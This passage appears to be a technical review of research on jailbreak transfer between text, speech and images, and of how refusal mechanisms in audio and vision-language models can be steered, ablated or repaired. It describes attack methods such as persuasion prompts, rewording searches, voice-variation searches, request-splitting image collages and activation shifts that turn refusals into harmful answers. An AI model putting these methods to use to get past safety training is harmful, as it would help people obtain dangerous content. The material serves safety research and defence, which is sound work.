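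In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence is a poor predictor of the size of the gap. ReNeLLM's divergence is about 15 times AutoDAN-Turbo's, yet their gaps are 0.26 and 0.25. Chen and colleagues treat ReNeLLM as a failure of transfer and AutoDAN-Turbo as a success, which fits the share of the typed score that each attack keeps when spoken (58% and 72%) better than it fits the gaps. Similar activations are enough for an attack to transfer, but an attack may also transfer without them, so a large divergence does not always mean a large gap.

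The divergence also varies by layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it is high in the early layers and falls substantially in the middle and late ones, where it drops below 2 for PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo prompts but not for ReNeLLM prompts. For PAP prompts, it could still fall below 2 when Chen and colleagues changed the voice's tone or speed, or used a different speech synthesiser.

The estimates are probably less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Compressing activations to 15 dimensions can remove differences between speech and text but cannot create them, so the full divergence may be larger than 0.02. The classifier may also miss differences that a more flexible one would find. The four large estimates all fall between 3.13 and 3.40, perhaps because the method caps them by keeping the classifier's probabilities from reaching 0 or 1. If so, the true values could be much higher.

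A single layer's activation may not meet the theorem's central assumption either. Each new word of a model's answer also draws on activations from earlier layers and positions, so two prompts could match at the measured point and still lead to different answers. The allowed gap of 0.10 for PAP is therefore an approximation and isn't guaranteed to hold.

Cascaded systems transcribe speech before a text model answers. Chen and colleagues treat them as the extreme case in which δ is zero and a jailbreak that works in text is certain to work when spoken. This holds if the transcript reproduces the typed prompt exactly, but the transcript of a ReNeLLM prompt may not, because the speech synthesiser has already lost some of the punctuation that the attack depends on.

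### What the bound implies for defence

The theorem limits the gap in both directions, so it also limits how much more vulnerable a model can be to speech than to text. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues state this as a corollary. If typed jailbreaks produce harmful answers with probability at most ε, their spoken versions do so with probability at most

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

Suppose a defence trained only on text reduced PAP's typed score on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 0.84 to 0.05. If δ stayed at 0.02, the spoken score could be no higher than 0.15, and the developer would have gained most of the protection without recording any harmful speech. With AutoDAN-Turbo's δ of 0.22, the upper limit would be 0.38, which is much less reassuring, and on InteractiveOmni there would be no upper limit.

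The defence must also leave the divergence δ small, which it may not do. Text-only safety training could change how a model represents typed jailbreaks without changing how it represents spoken ones. Typed attacks would then fail, but δ would grow and the bound would weaken, so the developer would have to estimate δ again after adding the defence.

Chen and colleagues did not test the corollary with an actual defence, but their results for plain requests support it indirectly. The models' existing safety training kept harmfulness at 0.04 for typed requests and 0.05 for spoken ones, and on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the estimated divergence for these requests also fell below 2.

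In JALMBench, plain harmful requests to LLaMA-Omni, a model with weak alignment, succeeded 9.6% of the time when typed and 58.9% when spoken. Peng and colleagues plotted the model's final-layer activations and found that harmful and harmless typed requests formed separate clusters, while spoken requests all fell into one. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless spoken requests stayed separate, and attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in text (6.9%) and speech (7.3%).

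Peng and colleagues also found similar rates for text and speech in GLM-4-Voice (18.7% and 19.5%), which converts audio into discrete tokens like those used for text. They recommend this design as the most promising way to make safety carry over between modalities, but their results don't consistently support it. Spirit LM also uses discrete audio tokens, yet plain requests succeeded against it 56.1% of the time when typed and 27.2% when spoken. Qwen2-Audio had matching rates for text and speech without using discrete tokens.

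The plots and divergence estimates do not establish that models use the same mechanism to refuse typed and spoken requests. Establishing this would require causal tests of the refusal direction in audio models.

### Attacks that depend on how a request sounds

The corollary applies to pairs of prompts with the same meaning. If an attacker changes only the voice or adds background noise, the closest typed equivalent is the plain request, which the model probably refuses already. Even perfect refusals of typed requests need not constrain such an attack, because the altered sound may push the activations far from any that text produces.

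Ordinary differences between voices seem to matter little on average. When Peng and colleagues varied the speaker's gender, accent and speech synthesiser, or used human recordings, average attack success stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%. An attacker can do much better by trying many alterations and keeping any that works. Attack success reached 88.9% with 600 altered versions of each recording.

One attack in JALMBench, AdvWave, did even better, at 96.2%. Peng and colleagues classify it as an audio attack, but in the version they used, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request before a synthesiser reads it aloud. Its success is therefore better evidence that changing the wording of a request helps a jailbreak than that changing its sound does.

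*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewording a spoken request with varying its voice, accent, emotion and language on ten open models. Plain spoken requests succeeded 7.1% of the time. The best rewording, which framed the request as fiction, raised this to 37.6%, and trying 20 versions with different voices, accents, emotions and languages raised it to 45.8%.

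This result suggests that sound matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Changing the language also changes the words, so that part of the attack could have a typed equivalent. The comparison is also uneven because this attack had 20 attempts and the fictional frame had only one. If attempts were independent, a 3% chance of success on each would give a 46% chance of at least one success in 20. They are not independent, since some requests are much easier to get answered than others. A fairer test would also give the plain recording 20 attempts.

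Feng and colleagues added VoiceShield, an input filter for speech. It cut the success rate of jailbreak instructions spoken outright from 17.6% to 0.4%, but the success rate of the search over voices fell only from 45.8% to 44.1%. A system prompt telling the models to be cautious cut the voice search's success rate to 9.8%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests they refused from 17.1% to 46.1%.

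Filtering a transcript is also unreliable against optimised sounds. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, found that unconstrained optimisation produced audio that encoded first-person speech with negative or sinister language, which a transcript might reveal. But their stealthier versions showed that text filtering could not reliably detect such attacks. The unconstrained attacks might also transfer from audio to text, since someone could type out the encoded speech. Chen and colleagues measured transfer only from text to speech.

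### Transfer between text and images

Displaying a jailbreak's words in a picture is the closest image equivalent to reading it aloud. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (*Reading Between the Pixels*, 2026) did this with 1,000 text jailbreaks and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The image figures below are for the text size that worked best on each model.

| Model | Attack success, typed | Attack success, in an image |
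|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Transfer was almost complete for Qwen3-VL and poor for GPT-4o. Balakrishnan and colleagues had turned off the cloud provider's guardrails, so an outside filter probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's result. Transfer also depended on the type of attack. Strings produced by optimisation succeeded against GPT-4o 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% of the time in images, but they worked about equally well in both forms against Qwen3-VL (71.6% typed, 72.9% in images).

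Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for an image counterpart to the alignment argument. They measured the distance between each typed prompt and its picture using two separate embedding models, which convert text and images into comparable vectors. Across text sizes, attacks succeeded more often when the distance was shorter, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93.

Legibility could account for much of this. Text too small to read produces both a large distance and a failed attack. Once the text was readable, the distance generally kept shrinking as the text got larger, but attack success levelled off. The distance is also measured outside the target models, so it is the same for all four and cannot explain why a jailbreak transfers to Qwen3-VL but not to GPT-4o. It doesn't predict which attacks transfer to GPT-4o either, since the optimised strings had a smaller distance than most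 of the other prompts.

Other tests confirm that an attack's success depends heavily on the target model. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) used 313 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least 0.5 on StrongREJECT. Requests displayed as text in an image succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 73% of the time against GLM-4.1V-Thinking.

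More elaborate images can work where plain text in an image fails. Against GPT-4o, typed requests alone succeeded 1.3% of the time. Adding an unrelated harmless picture reduced this to zero, but collages that split the request into parts raised it to 28.4%. Some of that increase may come from splitting the request, which an attacker could also do in text. But Chen, Dawoud and colleagues found that the pictures themselves had an effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. When they kept the wording the same and replaced scenes related to the request with scenes related to other requests, attack success fell by 12 percentage points. They found no significant effect on the other four models in their main tests.

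A text jailbreak can work on a model that accepts images without being turned into an image. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) took jailbreaks that had worked on language models and typed them into ten early image-text models along with a blank, noisy, natural or generated picture. The attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and the kind of picture made little difference. The weakness comes from the underlying language model, since the harmful request never passes through the image encoder.

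Images with optimised perturbations behave differently from readable attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models and found that an image optimised against one rarely worked on another, even when the two shared a backbone. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) compares optimised images with optimised text, both developed on Chameleon, an early-fusion model. When transferred to a LLaVA model, the text raised attack success by 32.5 percentage points and the images by 1.2. These results concern transfer between models, not between modalities, but they suggest why PAP prompts transfer so well. Any capable model can understand a persuasive argument, while a perturbation may exploit numerical details of the model it was made for.

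Some image attacks can still work when converted into text. In *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) converted an optimised image into a small pool of text prompts that jailbroke the backbone language model.

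## Do text and images share one refusal mechanism?

Text and images appear to share part of one refusal mechanism, at least for harm that words can express. In four open models, an activation direction found from typed requests also triggers refusals when the input includes an image. But the size of the shift needed to reach the refusal boundary differs between text and images, so a developer has to measure it separately for each.

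Aligned language models often become less safe once developers connect them to an image encoder, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the refusal mechanism never extended to images, so developers have to use harmful images to build one that does. The other is that the mechanism is intact but images fail to trigger it, which should be much easier to fix.

### Three early accounts

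In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues paired 1,110 harmful typed requests with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, answered 61.53% of them unsafely, compared with 1.91% when the requests came without pictures. Blank images raised the rate nearly as much, to 56.87%, so the content of the pictures mattered little.

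Their method, CMRM, reverses the representation shift. It runs the typed request once alone and once with a meaningless image, then adds the difference to the activation for the real input:

$$h^* = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

With α set to 1, CMRM cut the unsafe rate to 3.15% with a separate correction for each request and to 5.41% with one correction for all requests. If the user's picture is blank, $h_{\text{image}}$ and $h_{\text{blank}}$ cancel and only the text activation remains. CMRM's success therefore shows that undoing the image's influence restores safety, but it does not show which part of that influence had disabled refusal.

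*VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steers models using a direction that separates harmful from harmless typed requests. Adding a blank image raised attack success on LLaVA from 15% to 34%, and steering cut it to 6%. The main results measure side effects only by the fluency of the answers, so some of the improvement could come from over-refusal.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, examined the direction of the shift. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to tell harmful typed requests from harmless ones. The probes were about 90% accurate on typed requests but only about 60% accurate on requests with images, and they labelled about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe. Zou and colleagues concluded that images cause the model to represent requests as safer than they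 are.

ShiftDC replaces the image with a caption, measures how far the model's activation moves between the two versions, and removes only the part of that movement along the safety direction. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.6% for images that combined pictures with written words. The rate for typed requests was 49.2%.

One result from Zou and colleagues doesn't fit a simple shift. If an image moved every activation by the same amount, a new probe trained on image inputs should separate harmful from harmless requests as easily as before, but the probes they trained reached only about 65%. Images may therefore also make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, and moving the refusal boundary would not fix that.

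### The same requests, typed and in images

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text mechanism still works when images are present. They used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public benchmark that provides each request both as text alone and as text combined with an image. In their published examples, the harmful phrase is written in the image. The table shows how often six models refused.

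| Model | Refused, typed | Refused, with image | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

Every model refused less often with images. The results in Appen's studies were mixed, but most of their image prompts had the harmful request in typed text, next to a harmless picture.

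Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to rule out the possibility that the image versions were simply less clear. In one, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compared the two versions of each request and classified 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent. According to the published instructions, however, the models received only the typed part of the image version. If the harmful phrase was in the picture, they could not confirm that it matched.

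The other check is more convincing. When an open model did not refuse an image request, GPT-5.4-mini compared the answer with the original typed request. Depending on the model, 83% to 98% of the answers addressed the request at least partly, so the models had usually read the image. The samples were probably small, though. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not refuse about 966 image requests, but its percentages are consistent with a sample of 118, and those for LLaVA-NeXT are consistent with a sample of 16.

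An on-topic answer shows that the model understood what the user wanted, which Zhang and colleagues call recognising the intent. But a model could understand a request without representing it as harmful, so they had to look at activations to investigate whether the model represented the harm.

### Finding the direction and the boundary

They find the refusal direction from text alone, much as Arditi and colleagues did, by comparing harmless typed requests with harmful ones that the model refuses. They use the layer where the two groups' activations differ most in angle, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. The direction, scaled to length 1, is $\hat{d}$. Images would have been a poor source because LLaVA-1.5-7B refused only about six of the 972 image requests.

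To locate the boundary, Zhang and colleagues add a multiple of $\hat{d}$ to the activation of a harmless input and use binary search to find the smallest multiple that makes the model refuse. If adding $8\hat{d}$ causes a refusal and adding $4\hat{d}$ does not, the search tries $6\hat{d}$, then $5\hat{d}$ or $7\hat{d}$, and keeps halving the interval. They repeat this for 20 harmless inputs and take the median multiple, τ, as the boundary.

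The paper's most important result for dividing safety measures is that text and images share the refusal direction but not the refusal boundary. The researchers therefore run the whole procedure once with typed inputs and once with image inputs. The paper's summary obscures this result by referring to a "text-derived refusal boundary" that remains valid for images, when only the direction comes from text.

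A model with one boundary can have different values of τ for text and images, because τ measures the distance to the boundary from harmless inputs of the same modality. In the toy example from the first section, the boundary is always at a score of 4. The harmless typed request scores 2.0, so its score must rise by 2 to reach the boundary. With an image attached, the request scores −1.0 and must rise by 5. The harmful request scores 4.4 higher than the harmless one in both cases, so it crosses the boundary in text but not with an image.

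A threshold set on typed requests will be wrong for images whether the boundary moves or the activations do. Measuring τ for images takes only 20 harmless inputs, but measuring how far harmful image requests fall short of the boundary requires harmful images.

### Pushing harmless inputs into refusal

A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a model and make it refuse. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues applied pushes of the same size (τ for images) to 50 harmless image inputs per model, along the refusal direction, against it, and at right angles to it. The table shows how often each model then refused.

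| Model | Along the direction | Against it | At right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 6% | 4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 68% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 82% | 0% | 0% |

The push along the direction caused refusals in 68% to 92% of cases, compared with 0% to 18% for the other two. A direction computed without images can therefore make these models refuse inputs that contain images. D'Incà and colleagues also found that text directions transfer to images, but the directions caused over-refusal.

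Pushing activations along directions that represent other concepts would have been a stricter test than the right-angle control. Activations in these models have thousands of dimensions, so an arbitrary vector may not represent anything the model uses.

The results also suggest that the estimated boundary is too far out. A median push should move about half of harmless inputs across it, but it moved many more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is conservative, which affects the count of harmful requests inside the boundary.

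### Where harmful requests lie

The next table compares the share of harmful requests inside the estimated boundary with the share that the model refused.

| Model | Typed, inside | Typed, refused | With image, inside | With image, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.89% | 41.56% | 0.00% | 0.62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.79% | 30.35% | 0.01% | 4.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.56% | 82.00% | 42.59% | 49.79% |
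| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 88.99% | 76.23% | 51.85% | 49.28% |

The share of harmful requests inside the boundary and the refusal rate rise and fall together, as expected if being inside the boundary causes refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL, adding an image moves about half of the harmful requests outside the boundary, and the number the model refuses drops by a third of the total.

Even when the totals match, position and response could disagree on many individual requests. Qwen2.5-VL refused 49.79% of image requests, but only 42.59% lay inside the boundary, so at least 7% of image requests were refused despite lying outside it. At least 9% of typed requests lay inside the boundary, but the model did not refuse them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often position and response agreed on individual requests, which would have been a more direct test.

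Video seems to follow a similar pattern. *V-DEAL* (2026) reports that harmful video moves activations along a refusal direction, but usually less than explicitly harmful text does.

### Do images shift requests or blur them?

If images only shift a model's activations, a developer can correct for the shift. But if images also make harmful requests resemble harmless ones, any correction that catches more harmful requests will also make the model refuse more harmless ones.

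*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* separates the two effects using signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

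Here $d'$ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and $c$ is the refusal threshold. A higher $c$ means fewer refusals overall.

One version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 61.8% of harmful typed requests and 20.9% of harmless ones that sounded risky. These rates convert to z-scores of 0.30 and −0.81, which give a separation ($d'$) of 1.11 and a refusal threshold ($c$) of about 0.25. With a blank image, the model refused 29.3% and 4.8%, which gives a $d'$ of 1.12 and a $c$ of 1.10. Adding a blank image therefore sharply raised this model's refusal threshold but left the separation between harmful and harmless requests almost unchanged.

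The study covers 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total. A blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 settings, making ten stricter and only seven looser. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests moved in the same direction in all 14 settings where both changed clearly, and $d'$ showed no clear change in 11 of the 22.

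These results contradict the idea that images always make requests look safer. They also conflict with the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) that refusal depends mainly on the typed request. A correction that pushed every image input towards refusal would help the seven looser settings but make the ten stricter ones worse.

Blank images also provide a clean test of whether the model misreads the request. In most settings, the image came after the typed request. Because these models process tokens from left to right, the image could not change the activations for the request. Refusals still changed, so the image must have affected a later step, between the request and the answer.

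Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, attribute the 65% accuracy of Zou and colleagues' image probes to the test data. They argue that moving the harm from the text into the image also changes the wording, and that pictures convey abstract harms such as fraud poorly. They instead kept the typed request explicitly harmful and added an image. In the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, their probes then almost perfectly distinguished harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings.

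They conclude that the model detects the harm but enters a distinct "jailbreak state" in which it does not refuse. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, find that harmful image requests lie close to harmless ones along the refusal direction. Both findings can be true, because activations can match along one direction and differ along another. In the toy model, (5, 0) and (1, 3) both score 3.0 but are easy to tell apart.

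Probes show that activations contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work in which directions found by probes had no causal effect on refusal. Still, the difference between the two sets of probes suggests that adding an image to a clearly harmful typed request may shift the activations without hiding the harm, while putting the harmful content in the image can make it harder to detect.

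### Repairing the shift

Zhang and colleagues' repair, MMAligner, retrains the model so that harmful image requests land just inside the existing boundary. It uses 200 pairs from MM-SafetyBench and adjusts a small set of added weights, which takes about 0.1 GPU hours. If δ is how far a harmful image input lies inside the boundary, with negative values outside, training minimises the average of

$$0.5\,\ln(1 + e^{-\delta}) + 0.05\,\max(0, \delta)^2$$

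The first term penalises inputs outside the boundary, and the second penalises those that go too far inside. They balance when δ is about 1.2. Two more penalties keep the activations of harmless image inputs close to their original values.

Both limits matter. When Zhang and colleagues halved the weight on the second term, the refusal rate for harmful requests stayed above 99%, but the average score on MMBench, which tests general ability with images, fell from 70.7 to 63.8.

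With the standard weights, the four models refused an average of 99.8% of 772 harmful image requests that were not in the training data. MMBench scores fell by about 1.1% and scores on MMStar, a similar test, by about 1.6%. Refusals of harmless image inputs rose to at most 3.33%, but that figure may represent two refusals out of 60. Zhang and colleagues report no results for harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

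The repair also worked less well on unfamiliar material. On SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday safety risks, average refusals rose from 23.75% to 75%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the unmodified model's refusal rate differed between the two experiments. In the first, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused about six of 972 image requests. In the evaluation of the repair, the unmodified model refused about 196 (25.39%) of 772 of those same requests. The prompts, settings or scoring must have changed.

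Under the judge's instructions, an answer also counts as a refusal if it only describes the image or gives generic information. In the published examples, the repaired LLaVA-NeXT describes the picture without explicitly refusing. Such an answer is safe, but a user might think the model had misunderstood the request.

In the same tests, CMRM and ShiftDC reached average refusal rates of only 62% and 63%, and both substantially reduced general ability. The comparison is unfair to CMRM because Zhang and colleagues applied it at one layer with α set to 2. The original method used every layer with α set to 1, and its developers had warned that a value of 2 pushed activations too far and degraded performance. In their own tests, Wei and colleagues also found that CMRM and ShiftDC protected LLaVA-1.5-7B less well than first reported. CMRM cut the model's score on MME, another test of general ability,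 from 1,755 to 680.

MMAligner's success doesn't prove that the original mechanism was intact, since training can also create new behaviour. Another fine-tuning recipe also used 200 harmful examples and reached 100% refusal on the same test, but the models then rejected many harmless requests. MMAligner aimed at the existing boundary and achieved almost the same refusal rate with little loss of general ability, which is stronger evidence for its account than the refusal rate alone.

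### What steering cannot establish

The text refusal mechanism can make a model refuse harmless image inputs, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses that mechanism to refuse harmful images. It might refuse those through a different mechanism.

Ablating the text-derived direction would test this more directly. Qwen2.5-VL refuses about half of the harmful image requests, enough for such a test, but Zhang and colleagues did not run one on the unmodified models.

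The closest they came was an attack on the repaired models that pushed harmful image requests away from the boundary. The models still refused between 55% and 85% of the requests and gave coherent harmful answers to at most 30%, so refusal did not depend entirely on the score at one layer, even in models trained to use this boundary. The result is only weak evidence about how the models worked before the repair.

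Wei and colleagues took harmful image requests that an unrepaired LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and shifted their activations towards those of requests it had answered. This turned 68% to 80% of the refusals into harmful answers. Refusals of image requests therefore depend on a direction in activation space, but Wei and colleagues derived that direction from image inputs, so it may not be the reverse of the text refusal direction.

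The blank-image study tested adding and subtracting the effect of an image on Qwen3-VL-8B, which refuses more often when a request includes an image. Adding the average change caused by a blank image to 100 harmless typed requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from the same requests with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. This average change accounts for about half of the image's effect on this model's refusals.

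The same study used a refusal signal, similar to the score along the refusal direction, to predict how images would change refusals. In three of five models, the signal rose or fell with the refusal rate. In Kimi-VL and another version of LLaVA, it barely changed, although refusals of harmless requests rose by 19 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Images can evidently affect refusal in ways this signal doesn't capture, so the shared direction may not explain refusal in every model.

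The choice of harmful requests also makes a shared mechanism more likely to appear, because a model can treat a harmful phrase it reads in an image much like typed text. Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to harm that text can express. They exclude sexual or violent imagery that is harmful in itself, and optimised perturbations that exploit the image encoder. They write that if the backbone never learned to refuse a kind of harm in text, "there is no pre-existing refusal mechanism to reactivate".

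## Do images have a safety mechanism of their own?

Researchers have not found a compact safety mechanism for images like the one they have found for text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a study of ten open models by a team at SB Intuitions in Tokyo, identified 48 to 130 neurons per model that help to trigger refusals of harmful typed requests, but at most nine that do so for harmful images. Removing the text neurons also weakened refusals of harmful images, so the two kinds of refusal depend at least partly on the same neurons. The team also claims, on much weaker evidence, that safety for text needs only about five directions in activation space, while safety for images needs at least 50.

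Zhang and colleagues showed that shifting a model's activations along a direction derived from text can make the model refuse an image input. Their experiment does not establish what normally causes that shift when the harmful content is in an image.

### Three kinds of request, eight kinds of image

The SB Intuitions team started with 472 harmful requests and tested each in 24 combinations of text and image. The text was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in the picture. The image was absent, blank, random noise, a harmless photo, a scene depicting the harm, or the harmful request written in one of three styles. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the ten models, for five of the eight image conditions.

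| Typed part | No image | Blank | Harmless photo | Harmful scene | Harmful request as plain text in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 92.6% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Unrelated harmless question | 2.6% | 4.6% | 13.9% | 18.0% | 29.2% |
| Neutral request about the picture | – | – | – | 65.3% | 87.5% |

When the typed request was harmful, the choice of picture made little difference to the refusal rate on average. When the picture was a harmful scene, replacing an unrelated typed question with the harmful request raised the refusal rate from 18% to 91%. The team concluded that refusal depends mainly on the typed query, not the image.

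The second row is poor evidence that models overlook harmful images. If someone attaches a photo of a weapon and asks how to boil an egg, the right response is usually to answer the question. The team counts refusals in this row as over-refusal. Many of these refusals also have little to do with harm, since harmless photos caused almost as many as harmful scenes did. Gemma 4 31B and InternVL3.5-8B refused slightly more often with the harmless photos.

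The third row is more informative because the model has to use the picture to answer. The typed text is harmless, yet the models refused 65% of the time on average, ranging from 10% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93% for Qwen3.5-9B. Images can clearly cause refusals when the request depends on them. It is uncertain how much of the 65% is a response to harm, because the team does not report refusal rates for the same neutral request with harmless photos.

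Refusals were even more common when the picture contained the harmful request in writing. The team attributes this to the model reading the words, which triggers its text safeguards. But a written request also makes its purpose clear, which a scene may not, so the comparison changes both the form of the harm and how explicit it is.

The choice of requests also limits what the first row can show. The team kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused when typed, so images had little room to raise refusals further. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* calls the team's conclusion incorrect because a blank image changed refusal thresholds in most of its tests. Yet the two studies agree closely where they overlap. A blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 97.0% to 98.5% in one study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the other.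 Refusals of harmless requests that sounded risky rose much more, from 50.3% to 77.6%. So in this model, the image affects borderline requests much more than requests the model almost always refuses.

Even clear-cut requests were affected in at least one model. When a harmful scene was attached, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate for harmful typed requests fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, the model mentioned the image first, so the image may have changed how it interpreted the request.

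### Searching for safety neurons

In this study, a neuron is a single number that one component of one layer computes. Each model has around a million neurons at the last input token. That is too many to test one at a time, so the team first narrowed the list.

They ran 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests through each model, then kept the harmful ones that it refused and the harmless ones that it answered. Sorting requests by the model's behaviour reduces the risk of selecting neurons that merely respond to words about weapons or drugs. For each neuron, they computed

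$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{a}_{\text{answered}}}{s}$$

Here each $\bar{a}$ is the neuron's average value in one group, and $s$ is the typical spread within the groups. A neuron that averages 3 on refused requests and 1 on answered ones, with a spread of 0.5, has a $d$ of 4. The team combined the size of $d$ with the sign of the neuron's weight in a probe into a score, and kept neurons whose scores stood out by more than three standard deviations within their layer. This left about 2,000 candidates per model, and the team ran a causal test on the strongest 500.

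The causal test, called mean-activation patching, changes one neuron at a time. While the model processes a harmful request, the researchers replace the neuron's value with its average over harmless requests. They do this for 250 harmful requests and measure the average drop in the probability that the answer opens with a stock refusal phrase. They use the harmless average instead of simply setting the neuron to zero because the neuron may never normally be zero, and the unfamiliar value could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to safety.

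Changing almost any neuron shifts the model's output a little. To measure this background effect, the team patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate list and calculated

$$Z = \frac{\Delta - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

$\Delta$ is the candidate's average effect, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' effects. For example, if patching a candidate lowers the refusal probability by 0.021, and patching the controls lowers it by 0.001 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005, the candidate's $Z$ is 4. The team adjusted its threshold for the number of tests so that about 5% of the confirmed neurons should be false positives.

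A single search misses backup neurons, which contribute little until others stop working. The team therefore held the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the search, for a total of three rounds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in the three rounds. In the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B, it found only 50 of the eventual 130 neurons in the first round.

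The team then ran the same search with images, using 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, each with the neutral request. They also included a component they had left out of the text search, which should have made visual neurons easier to find. But they confirmed only 40 across the ten models, compared with 881 for text.

Two models had no confirmed visual neurons. GLM refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures in the search set, so it had little refusal behaviour to trace. Gemma 4 31B is a more convincing case because it refused more than 90% of them by a keyword count. The gap between text and images was similar in adapted models and those released as natively multimodal, so training on several modalities from an early stage did not remove it.

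The search could still have missed a visual mechanism. It confirms only neurons that have a detectable effect individually, so it would miss a mechanism that combines hundreds of tiny contributions. It also identifies refusals by stock phrases at the start of the answer, so it would miss effects on refusals that begin by describing the picture.

### Removing the neurons

The team removed a set of neurons by fixing each one at its average activation on harmless inputs. Removing the text neurons cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the datasets used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset.

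Removing the visual neurons had large effects only on images from the datasets used to search for them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had just one such neuron, and removing it cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from those datasets. Removing it had no effect on the 24-combination test, which uses other images, and no model's refusals fell by more than 6.3 points on that test. The team suspects that these neurons respond to surface features of the images used in the search, which is plausible because 82.5% of the harmful images came from a single dataset, BeaverTails-V.

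The next table shows how removing each set changed the number of refusals by GPT-4o on the 24-combination test. The figures for harmful typed requests are averages over all eight image conditions. "Harmful image only" means a harmful scene with the neutral request.

| Model | Text / visual neurons | Harmful typed request: refused | Change without text neurons | Harmful image only: refused | Change without text neurons | Change without visual neurons |
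|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | 84.8% | −72.0 | 62.1% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | 93.0% | −87.0 | 56.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | 98.3% | −11.1 | 89.2% | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | 97.0% | −27.0 | 88.7% | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | 98.3% | −8.0 | 93.4% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | 97.9% | −40.0 | 50.8% | −9.2 | +5.3 |
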